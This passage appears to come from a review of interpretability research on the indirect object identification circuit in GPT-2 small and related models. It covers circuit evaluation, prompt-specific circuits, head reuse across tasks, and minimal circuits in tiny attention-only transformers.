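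On DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference also depends on the order of the opening names. It is 2.83 when Mary comes first and 1.20 when John does. Nainani and colleagues point to previous token head 2.2, which attends from the word after a name back to the name. It gives the first name a weight of about 0.57 and the second about 0.27, which they describe as "first come, first serve". But in these templates the word after the first name is "and", and the word after the second is a verb, so head 2.2 may attend to the previous token more strongly from "and" than from a verb such as "went". The position signal had the same ambiguity between order and conjunction, and changing the joining word would test it here too.

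### Different circuits for different prompts

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) kept the template unchanged and compared the circuit's choice between the two names with the model's, prompt by prompt. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right and 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The model rarely fails on this task, and a circuit that always chose the IO name would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so the 99.5% is little evidence that the circuit behaves like the model. Under the same ablation, circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11% and 42% of the model's errors.

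Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 nodes, each a head at a particular place in the prompt. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Random additions of the same size and a simple bias toward the repeated name both reproduced fewer errors. Agreement on the other prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points. Because the model got far more prompts right than wrong, this small drop amounts to about 106 prompts, compared with about 137 more errors reproduced.

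In one trace, restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition and name mover heads, and the circuit then answered "Courtney", as the model had, instead of "Sara". In another, they changed the keys at a name. A name mover then retrieved "Katie" less and a negative name mover retrieved it more, and both effects favoured "Vanessa". In both traces, the familiar heads do their usual jobs, but on inputs that the published circuit leaves out. This fits Variengien's suspicion that different names involve different structures.

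Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, extends Franco and Crovella's method for tracing attention scores, described earlier. It treats each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as one candidate signal, then removes the most important candidates until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Because ACC++ uses the weight after the softmax, it counts a signal that only lowers John's score as a reason for attending to Mary. The older method could miss such signals. ACC++ also produces smaller traces, averaging 85 nodes and 154 edges on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 205 and 639 for the older method.

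The circuits fall into clusters, which depend strongly on the order of the two names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. The same heads receive different signals in different clusters. For GPT-2 small, this agrees with the opposite effects that Kissane and colleagues found on ABBA and BABA prompts. Franco and colleagues also tested IOI in several languages and found that the same components recur, but the signals between them are often specific to one language.

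*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) scores edges separately for each prompt and finds that different templates trigger different circuits, on IOI and other tasks. Because nobody can list every template, it concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. That conclusion is easier to accept for edges than for heads. Edges should vary more, because an edge between two heads represents whatever passes along it on a given prompt. When Nainani and colleagues changed the prompts, they needed new edges but no new heads. On tasks other than IOI, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions and worked examples share on average 73% of one class of task-related heads.

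*Beyond Patching* (2026) tested whether heads are reused across tasks by restoring small groups of them and measuring the effect on a range of tasks. Restoring a group of seven units, six of them from Wang and colleagues' circuit, improved IOI and had no clear effect on the other tasks. Numeric comparison relied mainly on two heads, 9.1 and 10.7. Kissane and colleagues had identified 9.1 as a head that continues sequences of numbers and dates, and 10.7 is the copy suppressor. Suppressing copies of a number in the prompt would help if the task is to give a larger number.

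Head 10.2, one of the IOI heads, also copies digits and completes web addresses, so the first result is weaker evidence that these heads are specialists than it appears. The other tasks apparently required neither ability. A list of tasks, like a list of ten features, can reveal a second role only if that role is on the list.

### How few heads the task needs

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, and it isn't obvious how many of them the task itself requires. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of IOI. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker after which the model must give the other name. The sequences draw on six names. The models have no MLPs or normalisation, and their residual stream has eight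 dimensions.

With one layer and one head, the model gives each of the two names a probability of about a half. With two heads in that layer it is always right. Adhikari looked at what each head adds at the final marker. For the names Mary (the answer) and John, the output of the first head lies closest to the sum of the two name vectors, and that of the second to their difference:

$$(m+j)+(m-j)=2m$$

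John cancels and Mary remains. The real outputs are less clean, since the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the repeated name's last occurrence and to the unrepeated name. On a single prompt, the head can't selectively attend to the unrepeated name. In a one-layer model, the final marker's attention score for an earlier name depends only on that name and its position. "John Mary John" and "John Mary Mary" start with the same two names, so the head must divide its attention between those two in the same ratio in both sequences. An average over many prompts can still favour the unrepeated name, because the third name affects how much attention is left for the first two. But the third name is the repeated one, and the simplest way for the head to use this is to make the model less likely to predict whatever name is in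 that position. Consistent with this, when Adhikari gave all names the same vector, the second head attended mainly to the third name.

In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the S-inhibition heads change where later heads attend rather than subtracting John from the output. A two-layer model with one head per layer is closer to GPT-2 small. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100 percentage points, removing it from the values by 93, and removing it from the keys by 27. S-inhibition heads also act on name movers through the name movers' queries.

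Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than a task requires because the same heads serve many tasks. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't show it. Training used all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy isn't evidence that a model could handle new ones. The repeated name is also always in the same position. In English it can appear almost anywhere, so a model first has to find it by comparing each name with the words before it. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate token and induction heads do this.
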